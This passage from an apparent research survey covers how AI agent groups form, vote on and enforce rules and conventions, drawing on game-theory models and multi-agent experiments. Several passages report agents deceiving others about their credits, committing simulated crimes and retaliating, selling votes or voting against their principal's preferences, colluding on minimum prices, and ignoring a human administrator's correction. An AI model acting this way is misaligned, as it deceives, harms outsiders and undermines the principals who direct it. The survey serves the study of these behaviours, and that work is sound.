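Agents don't need to vote on rules if they can move between groups with different ones. *Corrupted by Reasoning* tested this in 15-round games with seven agents each. In every round, each agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, or 40 if nobody contributed or punished. Both totals include an extra 20 tokens meant for sanctions.

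The table shows results for six of the nine models and settings. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
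| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

In an earlier version of the experiment with people, participants at first preferred to avoid sanctions, but about 93% had joined the group with sanctions by the final rounds. They punished more often than they rewarded. All the models did the opposite, so they lost fewer tokens to enforcement. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment removes four tokens in total from the two agents. With high reasoning, o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded, and its agents ended up with fewer than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

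Choosing good rules is therefore only part of the problem. The o3-mini agents with medium reasoning always joined the group with sanctions but contributed little more than half their tokens. Most settings, including this one, had five runs each, but o3-mini with high reasoning had only one. The experiments date from early 2025. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected with or without reasoning, so the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models may no longer hold.

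### Laws that nothing enforced

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a constitution and the power to amend it. The simulation, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues later rebuilt, ran five versions of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had roles, such as mediator and resource strategist, and more than 120 tools, including ones for assault, theft and arson. Their prompts and tool descriptions labeled these acts as crimes.

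The original constitution had five articles, the first of which said that the constitution was not final. An amendment needed the support of 70% of all agents. The proposer's support counted automatically, so six more votes were enough. The table shows how many articles each town added and how many of its agents survived.

| Model | New articles | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 10 |
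| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 10 |
| Mixed | 15 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Over the whole run, its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues regard anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. However, proposals passed automatically on the sixth additional vote, so agents that opposed them may not have had the chance to vote.

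Making laws didn't reliably lead to lawful behaviour. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but the Gemini agents committed 683 (Fortune, 2026) while adding 12 articles. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and cast no votes, and all of them died because they neglected their own survival. But Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which agents in the law-abiding Claude town falsely told others that they had run out of credits, more than in any other town. These cases came from only a few episodes, because an agent often repeated the same claim to several others.

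Nothing automatically enforced the prohibitions on crime. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents could report crimes, but the reports had no effect. The agents could vote to sanction or remove an offender, but this needed the same 70% support as an amendment. Victims could also retaliate. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent repeatedly set fire to buildings, including a Claude agent's home. The Claude agent threatened the arsonist and stole from it twice, although its counterpart in the all-Claude town had committed no crimes.

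These results come from one representative run per town, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs were broadly similar. The prompts also pushed agents toward lawmaking and conflict. For example, one role called for proposing taxes and penalties, and another for provoking disagreement.

The constitutions in Ricaud and Galushko's study suggest that agents also tend to overlook enforcement when they draft laws. Of 86 clauses about shutting down an agent, only 18 specify who may do it, and 27 clauses require due process or a similar procedure without naming anyone to judge the case. These gaps matter little while everyone agrees, but if two agents dispute a shutdown, they have no way to settle whether it was lawful.

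### Laws that run as code

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents pass laws that take effect automatically. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round. After each harvest, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round. An agent may propose a law as a short computer program that sets catch limits, moves resources or expels members. The system tests the program, shows the other agents a summary of its effects and enacts it if a majority approves.

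The table shows how often the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure covers 40 runs with eight models.

| Fishery | Without laws | With laws made by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is promising but not conclusive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the third setting, the lake's capacity falls to 56, so it can supply 28 fish per round, exactly enough for four agents. The group must then lose a member unless it has saved enough beforehand. Agents often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. Of 118 proposals that named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have expelled at least two, and only one of those 91 passed.

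When a single agent could enact laws without a vote, 15% of groups survived without starvation, but the difference from majority voting could be due to chance. Giving the models time to reason raised the figure to 27.5%, as did starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units. Every group that succeeded with reasoning expelled someone, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members, since agents could pass laws that shared it out.

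How the ballot described a law had a large effect on whether agents approved it. Rehm tested one law with immediate and delayed expulsion. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the summary named the agent that would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the summary named nobody. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so many agents had noticed what the law would do. Showing agents the full program instead of a summary didn't close the gap.

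Leaving a name out of the summary could be a form of manipulation, since it lets whoever writes the summary influence the vote. But not knowing who will lose can also make a vote more impartial, as in Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments. Agents were less willing to approve their own expulsion than another agent's when the ballot named the agent that would go, but this difference disappeared when it named nobody. The case for impartiality is weaker if the law's author can already predict who will be expelled, for example because the law targets the agent with the smallest savings.

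### How much to leave to the agents

Local knowledge is the strongest reason to let agents choose. Agents sharing a fishery can see that stocks are falling and change the catch limit before a distant designer notices. In experiments by Niranjani and colleagues, an outside program's rules did better than the agents' own in the original game, but worse when contributing became harmful. A group that can amend its rules can respond to such a change if it recognises the problem and agrees in time. Rehm's agents often failed to agree in time.

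Consent is a weaker reason to adopt a rule when the agents act for somebody else. In a further test, agents voted on their own expulsion when the lake could not feed everyone, and Rehm added one sentence to their prompts. When the sentence was about duty to the community, 91% accepted expulsion, compared with 2.5% when it was about self-interest. An agent's vote may therefore be better evidence of its instructions than of whether its principal would accept the result.

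The rules that agents choose may not reflect their principals' instructions. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, from the newsletter Free Systems, describes a class at Stanford's business school in which students' agents voted in a shared legislature. One agent sold its vote on every proposal, and another voted against its student's preferences on every issue without explaining why. The rules may also leave out the principals. Humans appeared in only 13 of Ricaud and Galushko's 40 constitutions, partly because the task described a world that belonged to the agents. Rules that every agent and principal accepts can still harm outsiders, as when agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment agreed on minimum prices.

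An outside authority can protect people who have no vote, break deadlocks and overrule agents that exceed their instructions. But it needs power over the outcome, because agents may ignore its advice. In the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents work together on open-ended goals, the agents voted a malfunctioning agent out of a game. The next day, a human administrator explained that the problem had been technical. The agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had lied. An outside authority can also be biased, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues' dishonest host shows, so independent principals have a reason to share control of it.

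Whether the agents or their principals should decide something depends on how much a principal could lose from the decision. Agents can settle reversible matters themselves, such as who edits a file first or how long a reservation lasts, and change the rule if it works badly. Their principals can decide in advance which concessions an agent may make, how many votes each kind of decision needs, and who can propose changes. For anything outside those limits, such as abandoning a task or expelling another principal's agent, the agents would stop and ask. This would sometimes be slow, and one principal who doesn't answer could hold up everyone else, so the principals also need to agree on what happens while the agents wait. In the conflict over three languages, for example, the original Python program could have stayed in use until the users replied.

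## Which norms arise when nobody chooses?

A group of agents can settle on a rule that nobody wrote, computed or voted for. Suppose that Alice and Bob's conflict comes up every day in thousands of repositories, between a security agent, which looks for flaws, and a tidying agent, which removes duplicated code. Their owners have made no agreement. Each agent looks at what agents of the other kind have done recently and follows the rule that seems likely to serve it best. As before, rule B (security fixes go first) is worth 4 to the security agent and 1 to the tidying agent, rule S (taking turns) is worth 2 to each, and both get nothing if they follow different rules.

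### Conventions and mistakes

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models groups like this one. Each agent chooses the best reply to an incomplete sample of what others have done, and occasionally makes a mistake. If nobody ever made a mistake, the first convention to take hold would last forever. With mistakes, any convention is eventually upset, because enough mistakes happen close together, but some conventions take more mistakes to upset than others. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time at one convention, which Young calls *stochastically stable*. If there are only two possible conventions, it is the one that takes more mistakes to upset.

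Suppose every agent follows B, and each looks at 100 recent moves. A tidying agent that sees 34 mistaken moves of S expects 0.34 × 2 = 0.68 from S and 0.66 × 1 = 0.66 from B, so it switches to S. Once enough tidying agents have switched, the security agents follow. Security agents lose more by leaving B, so they would switch first only if they saw 67 mistakes. Displacing B therefore takes at least 34 mistakes.

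If every agent follows S, the security agents switch to B more readily than the others. A security agent that sees 34 mistaken choices of B expects a payoff of 1.36 from B and 1.32 from S, so it switches. Upsetting S therefore takes 34 mistakes, the same number as upsetting B, and the model favours neither rule.

A small improvement in S breaks the tie.

| Rule in force | Agents that switch first | Mistakes needed if S pays (2, 2) | Mistakes needed if S pays (2.1, 2.1) |
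|---|---|---|---|
| B | Tidying agents | 34 | 33 |
| S | Security agents | 34 | 35 |

If mistakes are rare enough, the group now follows S almost all the time, although B still has the higher total, 5 compared with 4.2.

Game theorists call S *risk-dominant* in this case, which roughly means it is the safer choice for agents unsure what the others will do. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, points out that when there are two rules and agents who follow different rules get nothing, the risk-dominant rule is the one with the larger product of payoffs. Both products are 4 in the original game, and the improvement raises S's to 4.41. The Nash standard maximises the same product, but no agent in the model calculates it or tries to be fair.

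When a mismatch still gives some payoff, the long-run outcome can be worse for everyone. Suppose an old file format gives an agent a payoff of 3 whatever its partner uses, while a new format gives 4 if both use it and 0 otherwise. An agent adopts the new format only if more than three quarters of its sample uses it, but switches back if more than a quarter uses the old one. So the old format wins in the long run, and everyone gets 3 instead of 4. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, notes that a risk-dominant equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that continual mistakes drastically reduce the number of equilibria that last.

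The norm favoured in the long run may take too long to emerge to matter. If 1% of moves are mistakes, the chance of finding 33 mistakes among 100 moves is about one in 10⁴⁰, so whichever convention formed first would in practice stay. Smaller samples make change faster. If agents look at only ten moves and 10% of moves are mistakes, an agent sees at least four mistakes about 1.3% of the time. But with a sample of ten, four mistakes are enough to overturn either rule, even when S has a payoff of 2.1, so the model no longer favours S. Young acknowledges that such models don't directly predict how quickly a norm will form in practice.

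### Why lopsided rules are easier to dislodge

The tendency towards the middle is stronger when there are more rules to choose from. Young's example is a married couple's property. If one spouse owns everything, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if they own it jointly, each gets 3. The spouse without property gains so much from joint ownership that switching to it is worthwhile once a quarter of the other side proposes it. A switch away from joint ownership requires three eighths of the other side to deviate from it. Joint ownership therefore wins in the long run, and it would still win if each spouse got only 2.3 from it, a total of 4.6 compared with 6 for sole ownership.

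If the parties can choose from a whole range of contracts, the process ends up close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In another of Young's models, each party demands a share of a fixed sum and receives it as long as the two demands don't exceed the sum. That process ends up close to the Nash solution. A detail of the game, such as what happens when the parties ask for too little, can therefore determine which standard of fairness a group drifts towards.

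Access to information about past demands also affects the share an agent gets. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six people, as buyers, repeatedly divided 17 units with a computerised seller. The program usually chose the best reply to a sample of the buyers' past demands. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers came to demand the same amount, which ranged from 9 to 14 units across trials. Buyers who could learn about the seller's demands from four neighbours asked for about 10% more than buyers in a network where most had only one neighbour. The theory predicts this, because a few high demands by the seller can lower the expectations of a buyer who sees little else. On a platform, access to records of past deals could give some agents a similar advantage, even if nobody openly negotiates a norm.

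### Punishment and pointless rules

Young's conventions need no punishment because agents already lose out when they fail to match. Punishment can also sustain rules that benefit nobody. Suppose agents in a repository must add a line of verse to every edit. An agent loses 1 point by complying, and the others take 3 points from any agent that refuses. As long as the others keep punishing, each agent does better by complying, whether or not the verse is useful. Punishment could equally sustain a ban on verse or a rule that agents must delete outsiders' backups, provided the penalty exceeded the loss from complying. The agents also need a reason to punish, which a metanorm can supply. Anagnou and Salge add that historical accident determines which behaviour becomes established, so different groups enforce different customs.

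Young lists duelling, blood feuds and foot binding among the harmful norms that social punishment has sustained. Foot binding lasted for many centuries in China and then almost disappeared within a generation. Such sudden change is typical, because each person who abandons a norm makes it easier for the next to do so. But the people best placed to start the change may be reluctant. Duelling survived so long partly because it was entrenched among the upper classes, who had the most standing to lose.

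Rules that are pointless but harmless, which researchers call "silly rules", may help a newcomer learn whether a group enforces its important rules. Breaches of the important rules may be too rare to observe. Suppose a serious breach happens once in 1,000 interactions, while agents break a silly rule requiring a line of verse once in ten. A newcomer that watches 50 interactions will probably see no serious breach, but it will see about five missing verses and learn how the others respond. Silly rules also let enforcers practice on harmless breaches. In Axelrod's simulations of metanorms, enforcement decayed when visible breaches became too rare, and a harmless rule that agents often break might prevent this. The benefit depends on the same agents enforcing both kinds of rule. A group that punishes missing verses and ignores theft would mislead the newcomer. Every silly rule also takes some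 effort to follow.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions without central direction. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the *naming game*. The software repeatedly pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last five encounters, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

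Each model's groups favoured particular letters, even though all the letters are equally good and chance alone should decide which one wins. Sometimes the reason is obvious. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and the group settled on it.

But groups also showed preferences that their members lacked at the start. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 51% of the time on their first move, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The bias appeared in how they responded to experience. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By their third encounter, agents chose M about 56% of the time, and each successful match on M made the next more likely.

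*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to pairs of words and much larger groups, simulated with choice probabilities extracted from four models. Interaction sometimes reversed a preference. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

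Who can meet whom also affects which norm arises, and whether one does. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated agents that could meet only their neighbours in a network. The same word usually won whatever the network, but not always. When 100,000 simulated GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", they always settled on "she" if everyone could meet everyone, and always on "he" if each had four neighbours. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that groups of 16 agents in more centralised or clustered networks tended to keep several letters in use. The agents' choices were consistent with best replies to the moves they remembered their partners making, which is close to what Young assumes.

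Passaro and colleagues note that in experiments with people, groups settled on one name when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each person could meet only a few others. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared human results with those of twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten of the twelve formed conventions in most runs, but largely because copies of a model start with the same preferences among the names. The copies also all saw the names in the same order. When eight of the models were tested with the list shuffled differently for each agent, seven still agreed in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth failed in one run of three. Irrelevant details could matter too. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when its instructions described the agent's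 character in a sentence, but in none when the same description was in a table.

These experiments provide little evidence about agents with conflicting goals. Both agents receive the same reward for a match, whichever name they use, so neither has a reason to insist on one. If the letters were rules B and S, security agents would have a motive to keep choosing B after a mismatch. The naming game doesn't show whether rewards would then outweigh the biases models inherit from training, or whether the group would settle on a rule at all. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave unequal rewards to future work.

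### How few agents can overturn a convention?

A *committed minority* is a set of agents that always use the same alternative, whatever the others do. In terms of Young's model, these agents keep making mistakes indefinitely. In experiments with people, a committed minority could overturn an established name once it made up 21–25% of the group.

Language models vary far more. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. Names that a model's groups favoured were harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured name even abandoned it without any committed agents. In Bin Tareaf's tests, 20% was enough for two models, while two others kept their convention even at 40%, the largest share tested.

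The position of committed agents in a network can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few hubs have many neighbours and most agents have few. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. A company whose agents deal with everyone in a marketplace might therefore need relatively few of them to impose its preferred convention.

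Agents that prefer the existing rule should be harder to convert to a new one. In the running example, only the tidying agents have a reason to try to overturn B, but a security agent leaves B only if at least two thirds of the tidying agents it samples follow S. A small minority of tidying agents committed to S would mostly hurt themselves, since they get nothing whenever they meet a security agent that follows B. Thresholds from the naming game, where no agent minds switching, may therefore underestimate how hard it is to overturn a rule that favours one side.

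### Telling a norm from a race

Not everything that a group of agents does alike is a norm. If all the animals in a dry area drink at the same water hole, the landscape explains it. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that don't require knowing how the agents think:

1. **Regularity.** Does the agents' behaviour become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance.** If the agents lost the means to affect what matters to each other, would the behaviour disappear? (Behaviour that persists still counts if the same community maintained it earlier.)
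3. **Multiple equilibria.** If similar groups started under similar conditions, would some settle on something different?

The race for speed among trading firms passes the first two tests and fails the third. The first firm to react to a price change makes the profit, so each firm's speed affects the others' earnings. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip for a signal between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Every market with this design produces the same race, because the first firm to speed up would undo any agreement to go slower, and the others could not punish it.

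The terms on which Indian landowners and labourers share a crop are a convention. In a survey of more than 300 villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes. This is also a norm between parties with conflicting interests, because landowners and labourers want different shares.

The difference affects how someone could change what agents do. A village could move to different terms if enough people expected the others to move too, but traders can't escape their race by changing their expectations. Somebody has to change the market, for example by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions in which a few milliseconds no longer decide who profits.

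Anagnou and Salge conclude that the naming game with 24 agents passes all three tests, though it passes the third only weakly because the models are biased towards particular names. The game can fail the third test in the larger groups that Flint and colleagues simulated, because every group that agrees picks the same word. Restarting such a group would not produce a different convention, so a designer who wanted one would have to change the model or the available options.

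The tests are also easier to apply in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what is at stake. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" that also tries to help the supplier's agent. The agent has no score that determines how to weigh the two aims. Its training partly determines what it treats as at stake, so nobody can predict the norms among many such agents from a table of payoffs.

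### When the agents are alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice without communicating, which helps when they compete for the same thing. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal as quickly as possible. When two or more robots needed the same goal or square, each robot's own copy of a model chose which robot should have it. The prompt gave the travel costs and explained that the other robots ran on identical models. With five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with the best model they agreed in 99%. With the other two, they agreed in 61% and 71%. With all seven models, the robots finished sooner on average than when the lowest-numbered robot always had priority.

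But all the robots shared the aim of finishing quickly as a team. If each had aimed only to finish its own journey quickly, a robot that had to yield would have had a reason to ignore the decision, even after agreeing to it.

Similarity is harmful when agents need to make different choices. In the job queue from Anthropic's experiments, agents facing the same problem reacted the same way and together flooded the system. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their code branch the same name. Agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on one company's models, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

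Correlated behaviour also weakens the predictions of Young's model. Young shows that the same conventions win in the long run even if a new idea strikes several people at once, as long as each idea reaches only a small fraction of the population. A widely used model could break that condition. Suppose one model runs 40% of the security agents, and an update makes all of those agents follow S. Tidying agents would then find about 40 moves of S in a sample of 100, more than the 34 needed to upset B. An update that made 40% of the tidying agents follow B would upset S just as easily. The small difference between 33 and 35 mistakes would then hardly matter, and the group's convention could depend on which developer released an update last.

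## What happens when agents arrive with different norms?

The agents in Young's models start without firm views and adapt to what others do. Many AI agents will instead arrive with habits fixed in training. Suppose one company trains its agent to maximise the total payoff, and another trains its agent to avoid unequal results. Neither agent is selfish, and both principles are defensible. Each agent cooperates well with copies of itself, but when the two meet in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the first chooses B (4,1), the second chooses S (2,2), and both get nothing.

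### Cooperative agents that fail together

Stastny and colleagues call this state *normative disagreement* and tested how badly it damages cooperation. Their agents were small learning programs, not language models, trained with two algorithms known for producing cooperation.

An ordinary learning agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff, as if its partner's behaviour would stay the same. With *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), an agent also estimates how its adjustment will change what its partner learns next, though it is not given a welfare function.

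The other algorithm, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. Some amTFT agents maximised the utilitarian total. Others maximised an inequity-averse function, which subtracts β times the gap between the agents' rewards from that total. In a single round, this function gives B a score of 5 − 3β and S a score of 4, so S scores higher if β is above one third.

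Two of the four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid. Each earns 1 point for any coin it picks up but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour, so both do well if they leave each other's coins alone.

The other two games were bargaining problems. One was a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and the other was a version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect a "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it gives one of them a larger reward than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement coin". The agents' total reward is largest when they always take the Cooperation coin. A more equal arrangement lets the agent that gets less from the Cooperation coin sometimes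 take a Disagreement coin without punishment.

Stastny and colleagues compared agents that had trained together with agents from separate training runs. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed, and 1 meant the agents had reached the best outcome according to at least one of the welfare functions. B and S therefore both score 1, and a mismatch scores 0.

In the social dilemmas, agents trained in separate runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if their welfare functions matched, and much worse if the functions differed. LOLA agents also failed in Bach or Stravinsky, because some runs had settled on B and others on S. Separate training runs can therefore produce incompatible norms by accident.

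In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, two utilitarian amTFT agents scored 0.82. A utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse one scored only 0.12, but the score was 0.92 when the two agents swapped welfare functions. The first pairing probably failed because the inequity-averse agent earned less and took compensation, which the utilitarian agent treated as defection. After the swap, the inequity-averse agent would have been willing to compensate its partner, but lost nothing because the utilitarian partner didn't take compensation.

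The amTFT agents failed differently in the two games. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't treat a mismatch as defection, since nobody gains from it, so they had no response to it. In the Coin Game, they mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

These results show that normative disagreement can ruin cooperation, but they are weak evidence of how often it will. The researchers deliberately chose welfare functions that conflict, and discarded runs in which utilitarian training produced the egalitarian outcome in Bach or Stravinsky. In the bargaining Coin Game, almost all the LOLA agents learned similar, fairly equal arrangements, and pairing agents from different runs did little extra harm.

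### Looking for a principle in common

An agent might avoid such failures by accepting more than one norm. Stastny and colleagues call a policy *norm-adaptive* if it follows different norms depending on what has happened so far. They built one by giving amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent works as follows:

1. It picks a welfare function from its set and plays accordingly.
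2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, it picks again from its own set.
3. If its partner's behaviour looks like defection instead, it punishes.

An agent that checks for disagreement before it checks for defection avoids punishing a partner that only has a different idea of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable welfare function in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, a utilitarian agent scored 0.69 with a partner that accepted both welfare functions, and two agents that each accepted both scored 0.91.

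The search takes time if the sets of principles are large. Two agents that each choose at random between the same two principles match half the time, so they fail once on average before they agree. With ten principles in common, they fail nine times on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest first trying the principles that the partner is most likely to hold.

The agents built by Stastny and colleagues could choose principles only from a list the researchers had written, and they knew each other's payoffs. The researchers hoped that later agents would discuss the principles themselves. Language models can do this to some extent, as the truces among Anthropic's three coding agents show, but an agent can still misjudge which norm others are following.

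### Recognising the norm in force

*NormGym* tests this ability with 50 arbitrary norms, such as a ban on using one of the doors or a rule that queues must zigzag. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents. Any agent, including the newcomer, can break the norm, but a red X then marks it for everyone to see. The newcomer then has to complete tasks using what it has learned. The table shows how often newcomers finished the task without breaking the norm, both where they had learned it and in a new place.

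| Newcomer | Same place | New place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |

The figures for people overstate typical human performance because they use the best performance on each of 25 norms, not the average. The comparison between the two GPT-5.6 Sol rows is more informative. The model can usually follow a stated norm, so most of its failures come from not working out what the norm is. Claude Opus 5 had the most trouble with norms about dividing shared resources, such as who may take which seat, and succeeded on 30% of those in the familiar place.

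The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from watching others get sanctioned, and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must stay away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this rule go unsanctioned, but gave up the belief only after its own move was penalised. People reported relying much more on watching others. Training a small model on similar norms raised its success on new ones from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

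A newcomer that has to break a rule to learn it may not last long on a platform that removes violators. *NormGym* is also easier than many real settings, because the norm never changes and every breach draws an immediate public sanction. Where agents follow different norms, a newcomer must also work out whether a partner is breaking its own rule or following a different one.

### Why flexible agents get worse deals

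Even an agent that recognises its partner's norm perfectly may lose by adapting to it. If Alice's agent accepts both rules and Bob's accepts only S, they will always end up with S. Suppose Alice and Bob choose their agents' sets of acceptable rules in advance, and two flexible agents settle on B and S equally often. Ignoring the rounds lost while the agents search, the average payoffs are:

| | Bob's agent accepts both | Bob's agent accepts only S |
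|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice's agent accepts only B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob's agent is flexible, Alice gains by making hers stubborn, and Bob gains by making his stubborn if Alice's is flexible. If both agents are stubborn, Alice and Bob get nothing. They still have a conflict, but it is now over the agents' settings instead of the agents' behaviour. Game theorists call this kind of game *Chicken*, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

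Stastny and colleagues prove that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose Alice's agent follows a policy from an equilibrium that produces B, and Bob's follows one from an equilibrium that produces S. Alice's agent can then get at most 2, its payoff in the S equilibrium, because no agent can gain by changing only its own policy in an equilibrium. For the same reason, Bob's agent can get at most 1, its payoff in the B equilibrium. Neither can do better than under the rule it likes less. An agent designed to do better than this against partners with other norms is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so some partner can exploit it.

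The result can also be much worse than (2,1). If each agent treats any departure from its own norm as defection and never forgives, the agents can end up punishing each other forever, even though each follows a policy that is optimal by its own welfare function.

### The race to commit first

Refusing to compromise helps only if the other side finds out in time to give way. If Bob learns that Alice has irrevocably set her agent to accept only B, his best response is to accept B and get 1 instead of 0. Each principal therefore wants to commit before the other does. If they race to do so, they commit before learning what the other side wants or which compromises exist.

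In its research agenda on bargaining, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has too. Their successors would then demand 120% of the resource between them.

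One reply is that software can make commitments conditional. Each system could promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that can see this condition has a reason to demand more, so each system may prefer an unconditional commitment.

Letting agents read each other's code does not solve the problem either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants choosing a time for their principals to meet. The first slot gives the principals payoffs of (3,1), the second (1,3) and the third (1,1). They get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each principal might expect the other to submit a program that demands its favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own. The best response is then to submit a program that always insists.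 If both principals do this, the assistants choose different slots and the principals don't meet.

Agents can also discourage early demands by resisting some of them. Suppose Bob's agent gives way to a locked-in demand for B only 45% of the time. Alice's agent then gets an average of 1.8 by making the demand, less than the 2 it would get if both agents followed S. Against a stubborn partner, though, Bob's agent does worse with this policy than it would by always giving way. The policy also treats S as the fair baseline, so it discourages opportunists but doesn't settle an honest disagreement about what is fair. Alice's agent could just as sincerely start from B and refuse most demands for S, and the two would still often clash.

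### Making a failed bargain less costly

If some clashes are unavoidable, principals can try to make them less harmful. But agents that fear a clash less may hold out more often. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the agents play that leaves every principal at least as well off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. It reduces the damage from a clash without changing who gives way.

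*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or refrain. Commissions normally back their choice with an army, because an unarmed country is open to invasion. If both demand the desert, the armies fight.

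The parliaments could instead agree to keep their armies at home. Each commission would send only its country's leader, and two leaders who make the same demand do no damage. The parliaments would also tell the commissions to treat such a clash as if it were as bad as war.

| | With armies | What the commissions count under the new instructions | What the countries then get |
|---|---|---|---|
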